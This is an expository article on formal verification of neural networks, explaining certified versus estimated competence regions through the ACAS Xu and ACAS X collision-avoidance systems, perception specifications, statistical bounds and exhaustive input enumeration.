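# Certified and estimated competence regions in learned AI systems: what can be proven, what must be estimated, and how the boundary is found

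## What certified and estimated mean

A certified region of a learned system is a part of its input domain where someone has proven that the system meets a stated requirement on every input. An estimated region is a part where the evidence falls short of proof because it comes from samples, searches that found no failures, or a heuristic calculation. The distinction arises because training adjusts a system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a finite set of examples, but the trained system then runs on other inputs, usually infinitely many. Good results on the examples do not show how it behaves on the rest. For some systems and some requirements, it is possible to prove mathematically how the system behaves over part of the domain.

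### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the previous values z into max(0, Wz + b), entry by entry, though the last layer usually leaves out the max. Once training has fixed the weights, the function is deterministic and exactly defined. It is linear for any fixed pattern of units above and below zero, but the difficulty is that n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

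Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of certification methods, use a network small enough to solve by hand:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. This square is the input domain, the set of inputs for which a requirement has to hold. The requirement is called the property, and it is a precise condition on the output for given inputs. One example is y₁ > y₂, which might mean that one label scores strictly higher than another. At the input (1, 0), the outputs are 4 and −9, so the property holds. At (−1, 0), every unit is at zero and both outputs are zero, so the property fails and (−1, 0) is called a counterexample.

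A little algebra shows whether the property holds at every point in the square. Neither z₁ nor z₂ can be negative, so if either is positive, z₃ is positive too, which makes y₁ positive and y₂ negative. At least one of z₁ and z₂ is positive exactly when x₁ > −|x₂|, which covers three quarters of the square. The property holds at every point in this region, so the region is certified, and the proof did not require running the network on any of those points. On the remaining quarter, both outputs are zero and the property fails at every point, so that region is refuted.

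In the narrow sense used in verification, a system is competent on an input if it satisfies the stated property there. The small network is competent on three quarters of its domain for the property y₁ > y₂, but it may be useless for some other, unstated requirement.

### ACAS Xu

The best-studied real case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The standards group RTCA SC-147 developed it, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). It advises an aircraft, the ownship, on how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a table that scores every possible advisory in every encounter on a grid. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the raw table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning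 it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which still took up over 2 gigabytes, while legacy avionics would need a table under about 120 megabytes.

They trained neural networks to approximate the scores instead. One large network fitted the table well but took 50 times as long to produce an advisory, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering part of the table.

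Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two quantities select the network. There are five possible previous advisories, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists nine settings for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, which makes 45 networks. The selected network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. In the networks that verification researchers use, the lowest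 score determines the advisory. Each of these networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 units in all, and the whole set takes up less than 3 megabytes.

These networks are an early prototype, as Bak and Tran note in their paper's title. The operational logic is still stored in tables, and the networks do not reproduce it faithfully. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99% of the states where the table entry is clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70% of those where it is a turn. Julian and colleagues had measured 90 to 94% agreement on turning advisories, though for their single large network. Part of the gap may come from a difference in tables. Boniol and colleagues' tables hold nearly 90 million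 states for each previous advisory, far more than the 2018 table, so they may not be the ones that the networks approximate. An average over all states would hide the lower agreement on turns, because most table entries are clear of conflict.

### Proven, refuted, undecided, estimated

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network over a region or to find a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier and reports its results on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The fifth property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The verifier proved this property for the network tested, so the encounters it describes are a certified region for that property. The eighth property allows only "clear of conflict" or another "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory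 was "weak left". The verifier found a counterexample to this property. The seventh property forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. The verifier ran out of time on this property, so its region was undecided.

"Undecided" means that a particular verifier reached no verdict within its time limit, so the network may still behave correctly in that region. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the old seventh property, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and refuted 47.

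A single counterexample, as in those 47 verdicts, refutes the claim that the property holds throughout a region, but it shows failure at only one point, and the property may hold elsewhere in the region. A whole region counts as refuted on a map only if we know that the property fails everywhere in it, as it does in the bad quarter of the toy network's square.

A region can be both undecided and estimated, because "undecided" refers to the verifier's result and "estimated" refers to the evidence used when there is no proof. If someone samples encounters from an undecided region and sees no failure, they have some evidence about it but still no proof.

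A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or produces a counterexample; an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" however long it runs. An algorithm can have both guarantees on paper, but a program that implements it may lose them through bugs or rounding errors. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. On the ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition, three of the thirteen tools received penalties, which the organisers impose for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

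### Four strengths of guarantee

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength, so it helps to ask what is random in each claim and which assumptions it depends on.

| Guarantee | Claim | What is random | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic certificate | The property holds on every input in the region | Nothing | A sound verifier without bugs; the same network and the same arithmetic in use as in the proof |
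| Randomised certificate | The property holds on every input in the region, with a stated confidence | The samples that the method draws to build the proof | All of the above for the system that the method analyses, and independent draws from the noise that the proof prescribes |
| Statistical bound | The property holds on all but a stated fraction of inputs from a stated distribution, with a stated confidence | The test inputs, and the inputs still to come | Independent test inputs, drawn with the same probabilities as inputs in actual use |
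| Heuristic figure | A number, with no limit on how wrong it may be | Perhaps a sample, perhaps nothing | That the approximation happens to suit this network |

A typical randomised certificate is made by running a network on many noisy copies of one input and counting the answers. A theorem then uses the counts to give a distance within which the majority answer cannot change. The certificate covers the majority vote under noise, not the network on its own. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, evaluates deterministic and probabilistic methods separately, partly for this reason. A confidence level of 99.9% means that at most about one run in a thousand would issue a false certificate. A region with such a certificate counts as certified, as long as the confidence level is stated with the claim.

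A statistical bound guarantees less because, even when correct, it permits failures on a small fraction of inputs and does not identify them. These failures are worrying if an adversary chooses the inputs, since the adversary can search for them, but harmless if the inputs arise naturally. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) states that relaxing the worst-case requirement lets probabilistic approaches scale to large networks.

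The word "confidence" can have a different meaning in a paper than in the table. *PROVEN* (2018) describes certificates on the probability that a classifier keeps its answer when noise of a known distribution disturbs the input, and reports results with "at least a 99.99% confidence". Its certificates come from closed-form formulas, so the 99.99% is apparently a share of the noise, whereas a confidence level in the table is a probability over the draw of samples.

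Certified accuracy, a common headline number in robustness research, combines proof with estimation. *SoK* defines it as the fraction of test-set samples that a method verified to be robust. Each certificate is a proof that covers the neighbourhood of one test image. When used to predict robustness on images outside the test set, the fraction is a statistical estimate.

Julian and colleagues reported near-collision rates for ACAS Xu without statistical bounds. In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ for the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 near-collisions against 1,472. Two independent runs of the same system would typically differ by about 54, so a difference of 21 is too small to establish that the networks are safer. An interval around each rate would have provided a statistical bound, valid for the simulated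 mix of encounters.

A failed search for counterexamples also belongs in the bottom row of the table, even if the search method is sophisticated. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains counterexamples that its designers planted to be hard for standard search methods to find.

### A stable error and a million passed tests

Suppose a network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, and a verifier proves that no small change to the photograph alters the answer. Whether the photograph's neighbourhood is certified depends on which of two wordings of the property is used. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness requires the true label throughout the neighbourhood, so the photograph itself is a counterexample. Their "maximal safe radius", the largest distance at which the answer stays the same, refers to the network's own label, as does the definition of robustness in Katz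 and colleagues. Under that wording, the neighbourhood is certified even though the network misclassifies the photograph.

The proof certifies only that the network's output is constant, so the output can still be wrong. The same thing could happen in ACAS Xu at any encounter where a network and the table disagree. A proof could certify that the network's advisory stays the same nearby, even though it differs from the table's advisory at that encounter.

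The wording of the definition also affects published numbers. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier that correctly labels 83.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A verifier certified 66.04% of the images against changes of up to 2 steps in each pixel value, on a scale of 255, and timed out on 6.58%. The network labels another 11% or so correctly, but these images have counterexamples close by, and it mislabels the remaining 16.46%. If the definition used the network's own label instead of the correct one, some of the mislabeled images could be certified, which would raise the certified percentage even though the network gets those images wrong.

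If a network has passed a million tests on a continuous domain, the region those tests certify has no volume. They establish the property only at isolated points, and every region around or between those points contains untested inputs. Earlier practice for ACAS Xu had been to simulate 1.5 million encounters, which Katz and colleagues called insufficient to prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour. If failures make up one ten-millionth of the inputs in use, a million independent tests will miss them all about 90% of the time.

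If the tests were drawn independently from the operating distribution (the probabilities with which inputs occur in actual use), they support a statistical upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million, at 95% confidence. If an engineer picked them by hand, they support only a heuristic figure.

Turning test results into a certificate requires a further fact that links the untested inputs to the tested ones. A proven limit on how fast the outputs can change is enough if the tests lie close together and pass with sufficient margin for that limit. Rounding the inputs can also provide the link. Bak and Tran describe rounding every input to a finite grid before it reaches the network, so that running the network once on each grid point proves or refutes the property for the rounded system.

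## Stating the domain and the property

Before a verifier can prove anything, someone has to write the requirement in mathematical form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each problem in the yearly competition for verifiers as a network, a time limit and a property with two parts. The precondition defines a set of inputs, and the postcondition defines which outputs are acceptable for them. If nobody can write both parts, a verifier cannot check the requirement, and all the evidence about it will be estimates.

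The domain and the property are both easy to state for ACAS Xu, where "near and approaching from the left" becomes a range for each input and "strong right" becomes a comparison of five scores. The domain is harder to state for camera images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driving network that should never suggest a strong left turn when the road bends strongly to the right. The property is a simple inequality on the steering output, but nobody knows how to express "the road bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixel values.

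### Common properties and what they prove

Where a trusted answer exists for every input, the property can be agreement with that reference. If a network replaces a table, its advisory should match the table's in every state. A proof then shows that the network reproduces the table, including its mistakes. The proof covers states between table entries only if the property also includes a rule for filling them in. Other versions allow a tolerance. For the competition's learned indexes, which are networks that predict where a database keeps a record, the properties pair each interval of inputs with an interval of permitted outputs.

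Stating a local robustness property requires only a dataset and a measure of distance. If the network outputs a number rather than a label, the postcondition is that the number stays within a band. One competition benchmark uses networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its robustness properties let between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5 to 40%. Even thousands of such local proofs leave most of a high-dimensional domain uncovered.

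Monotonicity requires the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output. It suits networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, because a broader query cannot return fewer. Stating this property does not require knowing the correct count, but proving it establishes only the direction of change. If the property allows ties, a network that always outputs 1,000 satisfies it. For a smooth function, monotonicity is a condition on the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input). Singh et al. (2025) cover gradient-based properties alongside output-based ones in their monograph on network analysis.

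An output-range property requires the output to stay within limits whenever the inputs do. One benchmark applies it to networks that predict operating settings for a power grid. The predictions should satisfy limits on voltages, generators and transmission lines to within a tolerance. The exact limits involve sines and cosines, which the competition's file format could not express, so the benchmark's designers added layers to the network that calculate the violations. They acknowledge that the variations in load do not exactly match physical laws, so a counterexample might be a load pattern that no real grid would produce.

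Safety over time, such as an aircraft staying on a runway, concerns the later states of a whole system, so it requires a model of how the system moves. One way to state it uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step, as a swinging pendulum's energy falls because of friction. If the quantity starts below some level, the system can never leave the region below that level. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the approximate quadrotor and extends to a real one only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

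When the controller reads a sensor, stating the property also requires a model of the sensor. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) verifies a robot that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The method requires a mathematical model of how the robot's position determines the scan.

### Specifying perception through states of the world

Cheng and colleagues found that letting every pixel take any value, which avoids having to describe images, always produces counterexamples. They also found that experts reject these counterexamples because the images, some with no texture, are so unlike anything a camera would record.

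Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the world instead of the image. Their specification starts from a state space, the set of all situations in which the network should work. An observation process g maps each state s to the set of inputs that a sensor could produce there, and a function λ gives the correct answer λ(s). The input domain is then every input that some state in the state space could produce. Two states can produce the same image, so an input x may have several correct answers, and the error at x is the largest distance between the network's output and any of them:

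e(x) = max |f(x) − λ(s)|, over all states s that could produce x

This definition gives every input in the domain at least one correct answer. It therefore avoids a weakness of local robustness that Yang and Rinard point out, which is that only the centre of each region has a label.

Their algorithm, Tiler, bounds the error in five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small tiles that together cover it.
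2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest correct answers, l and u.
3. Compute a box in input space that contains every input the tile could produce.
4. Use a verifier to bound the network's output over the whole box, between l′ and u′.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the error bound for the tile.

Suppose the correct answers in a tile run from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's outputs over the box lie between 9.5 and 10.8. The error is then at most 0.8 for every state in the tile. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of the range of correct answers, because the method compares two ranges without tracking which output belongs to which state.

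The first case study concerns a camera above an idealised straight road. The camera can shift sideways by up to 40 units, at roughly 5 centimetres per unit, and turn by up to 60 degrees either way. A small network estimates the offset and the angle from a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels. Yang and Rinard divided this state space into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees and solved four optimisation problems for each, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. In 99% of the state space, the proven bound on the offset error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

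They also sampled camera positions within each tile and found an offset error of 9.12 units. The network's worst offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, so most of the large bound comes from real network error rather than a loose proof.

Tiler can also start with coarse tiles and divide only those that fail. With error limits of 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees, this method verified 99.7% of the state space in 9.05 hours, while uniform tiles took 45.5 hours for the same share. The limits came from the 99th percentiles of the earlier bounds, so the 99.7% measures the algorithm's efficiency and does not show that the network is accurate enough for any particular job.

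In the second case study, a network classifies a sign as a square, triangle or circle from a LiDAR scan of 32 × 32 beams. The Gaussian noise on each beam is unbounded, so no box can contain every possible scan. Yang and Rinard widened the boxes by five standard deviations on each side. If the noise is independent between beams, about one scan in 1,700 falls outside its box, by direct calculation. The proof does not cover those scans, though the network may still classify them correctly.

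Yang and Rinard verified 96.9% of the state space with 5,400 tiles per shape and 98.6% with 21,600. Adaptive tiling also reached 98.6%, in about a fifth of the time. For triangles, they proved the network correct on every tile. On some failed tiles, the verifier's counterexamples did not look like scans of the true shape, because the boxes contain inputs that no state would produce. A tile with only such counterexamples is undecided, since the network may be correct on every scan that could occur there. Other counterexamples resembled the true shape, which suggests a real weakness nearby.

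The boxes can also be used to check whether a new input belongs to the domain. Yang and Rinard tested this check on 500 legal road images, 500 with random noise added and 500 of a different road, which was wider and had a double centreline. It accepted all the legal images and flagged all the others. The check is guaranteed to accept legal images because the boxes cover every image that the state space could produce. Its miss rate on other images can only be estimated. If it misses none of 500 independent images of one kind, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that kind is about 0.6%. An input inside a box may still be one that no state would produce, and Yang and Rinard knew of no tractable way to determine this for their road images.

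These guarantees depend on the model of the scene, which contains no other vehicles, shadows or worn paint. Modeling them would add quantities to the state space, and each added quantity multiplies the number of tiles. A third quantity divided into 100 steps would increase the computation from 15 hours to about two months at the same rate per tile.

### Learned substitutes for a precondition

Most scenes are too complicated for an exact observation process, so researchers have used learned models to describe the inputs. Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. People labelled images by whether the road bends to the right, and the researchers trained a small second network, the characteriser, to reproduce those labels from the values in a late layer of the driving network. The verifier then searched for values in that layer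 that the characteriser classifies as a right bend but that make the driving network steer far to the left. The proof involves only the last few layers, so it is feasible even for a very large network.

The layer's values need limits too, or the verifier would check values that no image produces. Cheng and colleagues took the limits from training images of one stretch of the German A9 motorway, and proposed a monitor that warns when a value falls outside them during operation. Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. For other preconditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance, perhaps because the late layers had discarded that information.

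The proof assumes that the characteriser recognises every right bend, and the monitor does not catch its mistakes. For an imperfect characteriser, Cheng and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. This guarantee can look strong even when the characteriser misses many right bends. If 2% of images show right bends and the characteriser misses half of them, γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, even though half of all right bends lie outside the proof. The share of right bends that the characteriser misses would be more useful.

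*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera of a taxiing aircraft with a generative model. The model is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which is far easier to verify than a controller with 128 pixels as inputs.

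*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists several simplifications needed for the proof. The original colour images of 200 × 360 pixels were reduced to grey images of 8 × 16, and a smaller network trained to imitate the GAN replaced it. The proof therefore covers a network that imitates the GAN, which itself imitates the camera. It would hold on the runway only if every real image had a generated counterpart to which the controller responds in the same way, and the training does not guarantee this.

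Researchers can test how well generated images match real ones, but the result is an estimate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares generated images with real frames held out of training, for taxiing and for emergency braking. It plots the median and the middle half of the positions or distances that the perception network outputs for each. Such a plot can reveal a poor generator, but it omits the most extreme half of the outputs, which matter most for a claim about every image.

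Unlike two shades of grey, two sentences have no continuous range between them, so verification takes place in an embedding space, where a separate function has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the example of a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. They take one such question, generate variations, embed them all and enclose the resulting points in a box, which they may rotate for a closer fit. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. In safeNLP, the competition's benchmark of this kind, the classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

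The proof covers the classifier but not the embedding, and most points in a box correspond to no sentence. For boxes of a fixed size around single sentences, Casadio and colleagues found that smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer of the new phrasings that users might type. Boxes built from variations of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more of these phrasings. A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. Their example is a machine-written paraphrase that asks whether someone takes pleasure in conversation, which is no longer a question about being human. If its embedding lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

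Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting three figures: the share of boxes verified, the share of new phrasings that fall inside them, and the rate of sentences that fall inside by mistake. The first comes from verification, and the other two are estimates that depend on how the test sentences were made. The postcondition, at least, is simple in this task because the network only assigns a class, but it is hard to state too when a model writes text.

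### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles usually begin by describing the operational design domain in words. This is the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as motorways in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. To turn the description into an input domain, someone has to specify which sensor readings those conditions can produce. Yang and Rinard's state space specifies these readings exactly for a simple world, while Cheng and colleagues approximated them with recordings from one road.

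ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise when no component has failed but the intended function is inadequate for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera system that is working as designed. The standard divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Developers aim to shrink both hazardous groups. They change the design or restrict its use where the hazard is known, and they look for hazards they have not yet identified.

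A proof can cover known kinds of scenario, including particular cases that nobody has tried. Yang and Rinard's road proof covers infinitely many camera positions, though they rendered only finitely many. A proof cannot cover an unknown kind of scenario, because no precondition describes it. If the developers had never thought of a double centreline, no verifier working from their specification would have found it, but test driving might have. The rate at which new kinds of scenario turn up in test driving gives a rough idea of how many remain.

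### Whether harm in the world can be specified

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this approach to AI systems much more broadly. The proposal requires a world model that describes mathematically how a system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The guarantee is relative to the world model, as in Yang and Rinard's work.

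In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that such proofs can give strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that a proof is about symbols and does not cover the step from symbols to the world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

Both sides accept that a proof depends on its model, but they disagree about how good the models can be for the harms that matter. A model does not have to be exact if it is conservative, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. Tiler's boxes work this way, though some tiles fail only because the boxes are too large. But whether a model allows everything that could happen depends on the world, so the evidence for it has to come from measurement.

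For camera geometry or the motion of an aircraft, engineers can measure a model's error and add a margin. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a requirement such as "the system's advice never leads to serious injury", which depends on what people do with the advice and on their health. Nobody has a conservative model of those things that is also narrow enough to prove anything useful. A developer can still prove a narrower property, such as that a medical device never exceeds a fixed dose, but whether that dose is safe for a particular patient remains a medical judgement.

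## Checking every input

If an input domain is finite and small enough, a developer can run the network on every input. Each input either passes or is a counterexample, so none is left undecided. The method needs only a way to list the inputs and a rule for judging each output.

*Spec2Weights* (2026) covers networks whose weights a language model writes from a specification, without training. One of them acts as an 8-bit arithmetic unit with 327,680 possible inputs, the number expected for five operations on every pair of 8-bit numbers (5 × 2¹⁶). Checking every input took 4.5 seconds and found no errors.

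Computers round as they add, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines that add in a different order. *Spec2Weights* proves that the order makes no difference if ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly the right value in every layer, for every input in the domain. One run through the domain is then a proof for any order of addition. Trained weights rarely meet this condition, so the check on a trained network should use the same arithmetic as the deployed system.

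A finite check is sometimes enough even for an infinite domain. Another of these networks finds genes in DNA of any length. Its internal memory can reach only three states, so checking how it behaves from each state covers every possible sequence.

### Making the domain finite by rounding

The inputs to ACAS Xu include distances, angles and speeds, which vary continuously. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, make this domain finite by rounding each input before it reaches the network. If f is the original network and q is the rounding step, the deployed system computes

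f_q(x) = f(q(x))

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of values for each input. Jia and Rinard used the values in the lookup table: 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft. That makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points.
2. Add a layer in front of the network that replaces each input with the nearest allowed value.
3. For a given property, collect every grid point that some input satisfying the precondition rounds to.
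4. Run the network on those grid points and check the postcondition at each one.

The network receives only grid points, so if they all pass, the property holds for every input that satisfies the precondition. If a grid point fails, every input that rounds to it gets the same bad output, so the property is false for all of those inputs that satisfy the precondition.

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data, so they modified a related open-source system to generate tables and trained two networks on them. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 units, and the large one has seven of 100. They timed verification of the ninth ACAS Xu property, which usually takes verifiers the longest. It requires a "strong left" when an intruder is near, even if the previous advisory was "weak right". They compared their times with those of ReluVal, a verifier that bounds a network's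 outputs over whole ranges of inputs.

| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, on several processor cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| The property's 60 grid points, on one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points, on one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Jia and Rinard claim a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. The ratio is about 86,000 for the large network but only about 300 for the small one, and ReluVal's task was harder because it covered a continuous region. The last row matters more in practice because, after one pass over the grid, which takes less than a second, a developer can check any number of properties against the stored outputs.

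A check can easily miss a case, as the count of 60 shows. As described, it covers the grid points inside the property's region. The region extends to an angle of −0.4 radians, but the allowed angles are about 0.157 apart, so −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the region. Step 3 requires checking these outside points too, and the full pass over the grid includes them.

Enumeration works for any architecture because it only requires running the network. A conventional verifier has to model every type of layer, and its running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. Jia and Rinard mention continuous-depth models, which solve a differential equation instead of applying a stack of layers. Extending a verifier to them would take considerable work, but enumeration needs no changes.

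The certificate covers the network with the rounding step, not the original network, which has only passed tests at the grid points. The deployed system therefore has to keep the rounding step, which adds about 2% to the running time.

Rounding also makes the system cruder, because the allowed angles are 9 degrees apart and every encounter in a grid cell gets the same advisory. If one property requires a left turn in part of a cell and another requires a right turn elsewhere in that cell, no network can satisfy both. In earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues, taking the advisory from the nearest table entry avoided collisions effectively. The check on the rounded network is therefore a proof, but the evidence that rounding is acceptable in flight is an estimate based on simulations. Bak and Tran later extended the idea to whole encounters, in which each advisory affects the next input.

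"Quantisation" also means reducing the precision of the arithmetic inside a network, which is a different operation. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard for one class of specifications. Verifying ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier. Checking every input avoids this difficulty when the inputs are few enough to enumerate, because the check never analyses the internal arithmetic.

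### How many cases are too many

A developer can refine the grid if it is too coarse. Halving the spacing of all five inputs multiplies the number of points by about 32, to roughly 28 million, which the large network would process in about half a minute. After four halvings, the check would take more than ten days.

Every domain on a digital computer is finite, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. With k inputs of b bits each, there are 2^(kb) cases. The times below assume a million cases per second, which is close to the large network's speed on one core.

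| Domain | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs at 8 bits each | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Two inputs at 32 bits each | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³⁶ years |
| A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels at 8 bits each | 2⁶²⁷², about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | more than 10¹⁸⁷⁴ years |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A hundred cores could check every input in the first row in about three hours, but no computer could finish the last two rows. Making a computer a thousand times as fast adds only ten bits to the length of input it can check exhaustively.

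Enumeration is usually the best choice for a small network with up to around 40 bits of input, because it is simple and gives an exact answer for every input. Above that, the developer can try to shrink the domain with coarser rounding or a narrower precondition. Jia and Rinard also suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together, which avoids listing combinations that never occur. If the domain is still too large, a proof has to cover many inputs at once, and any part of the domain without such a proof must be estimated, for example by sampling.

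### Comparing the ACAS X table with proven safe regions

One exhaustive check close to this limit covered the version of ACAS X for piloted aircraft, which advises pilots on climbing and descending. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared its advisories with proven safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points in its score table. The table was computed by optimisation and is not a neural network, but the same comparison would work for a network evaluated at those points.

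Whether an advisory is safe depends on what happens after the pilot receives it, so Jeannin and colleagues derived a safe region for each advisory. They define a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and the pilot responds at once. The lowest path that obeys it curves upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, then climbs steadily at 1,500 feet per minute.

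Let r be the horizontal distance at the start, v the closing speed and h the intruder's starting height relative to the ownship. Let h_t be the height of the lowest path after t seconds, adjusted for the intruder's own climb or descent. The advisory is safe if, at every time t,

|r − vt| > 500 or h − h_t < −100

The condition requires that the intruder always be either far enough away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the lowest path. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near-collision can occur if every advisory meets its condition. They also derived an equivalent formula without "at every time t", which reduced each comparison to simple arithmetic. The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

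For pilots who react after 3 seconds, 97.7% of the table's points were "safe or unresolvable". At an unresolvable point, no available advisory meets its condition. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory did not meet its condition but another advisory would have.

The 97.7% therefore overstates the share found safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) counted unresolvable points separately and restricted this comparison to about 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". With the same delay and a similar limit on the pilot's acceleration, they found 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable points. That leaves about 86% of the compared points where the advisory was provably safe.

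Many of the counterexamples are harmless, because the condition assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a looser condition, which an advisory meets if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. They applied it to the whole table under 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, and the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million. After subtracting both the counterexamples and the unresolvable points, between 97.7% and 98.3% of the table met the looser condition.

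Other counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, which is descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude while still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. The table advises the ownship not to climb, and if the pilot levels off, the aircraft pass within 67 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

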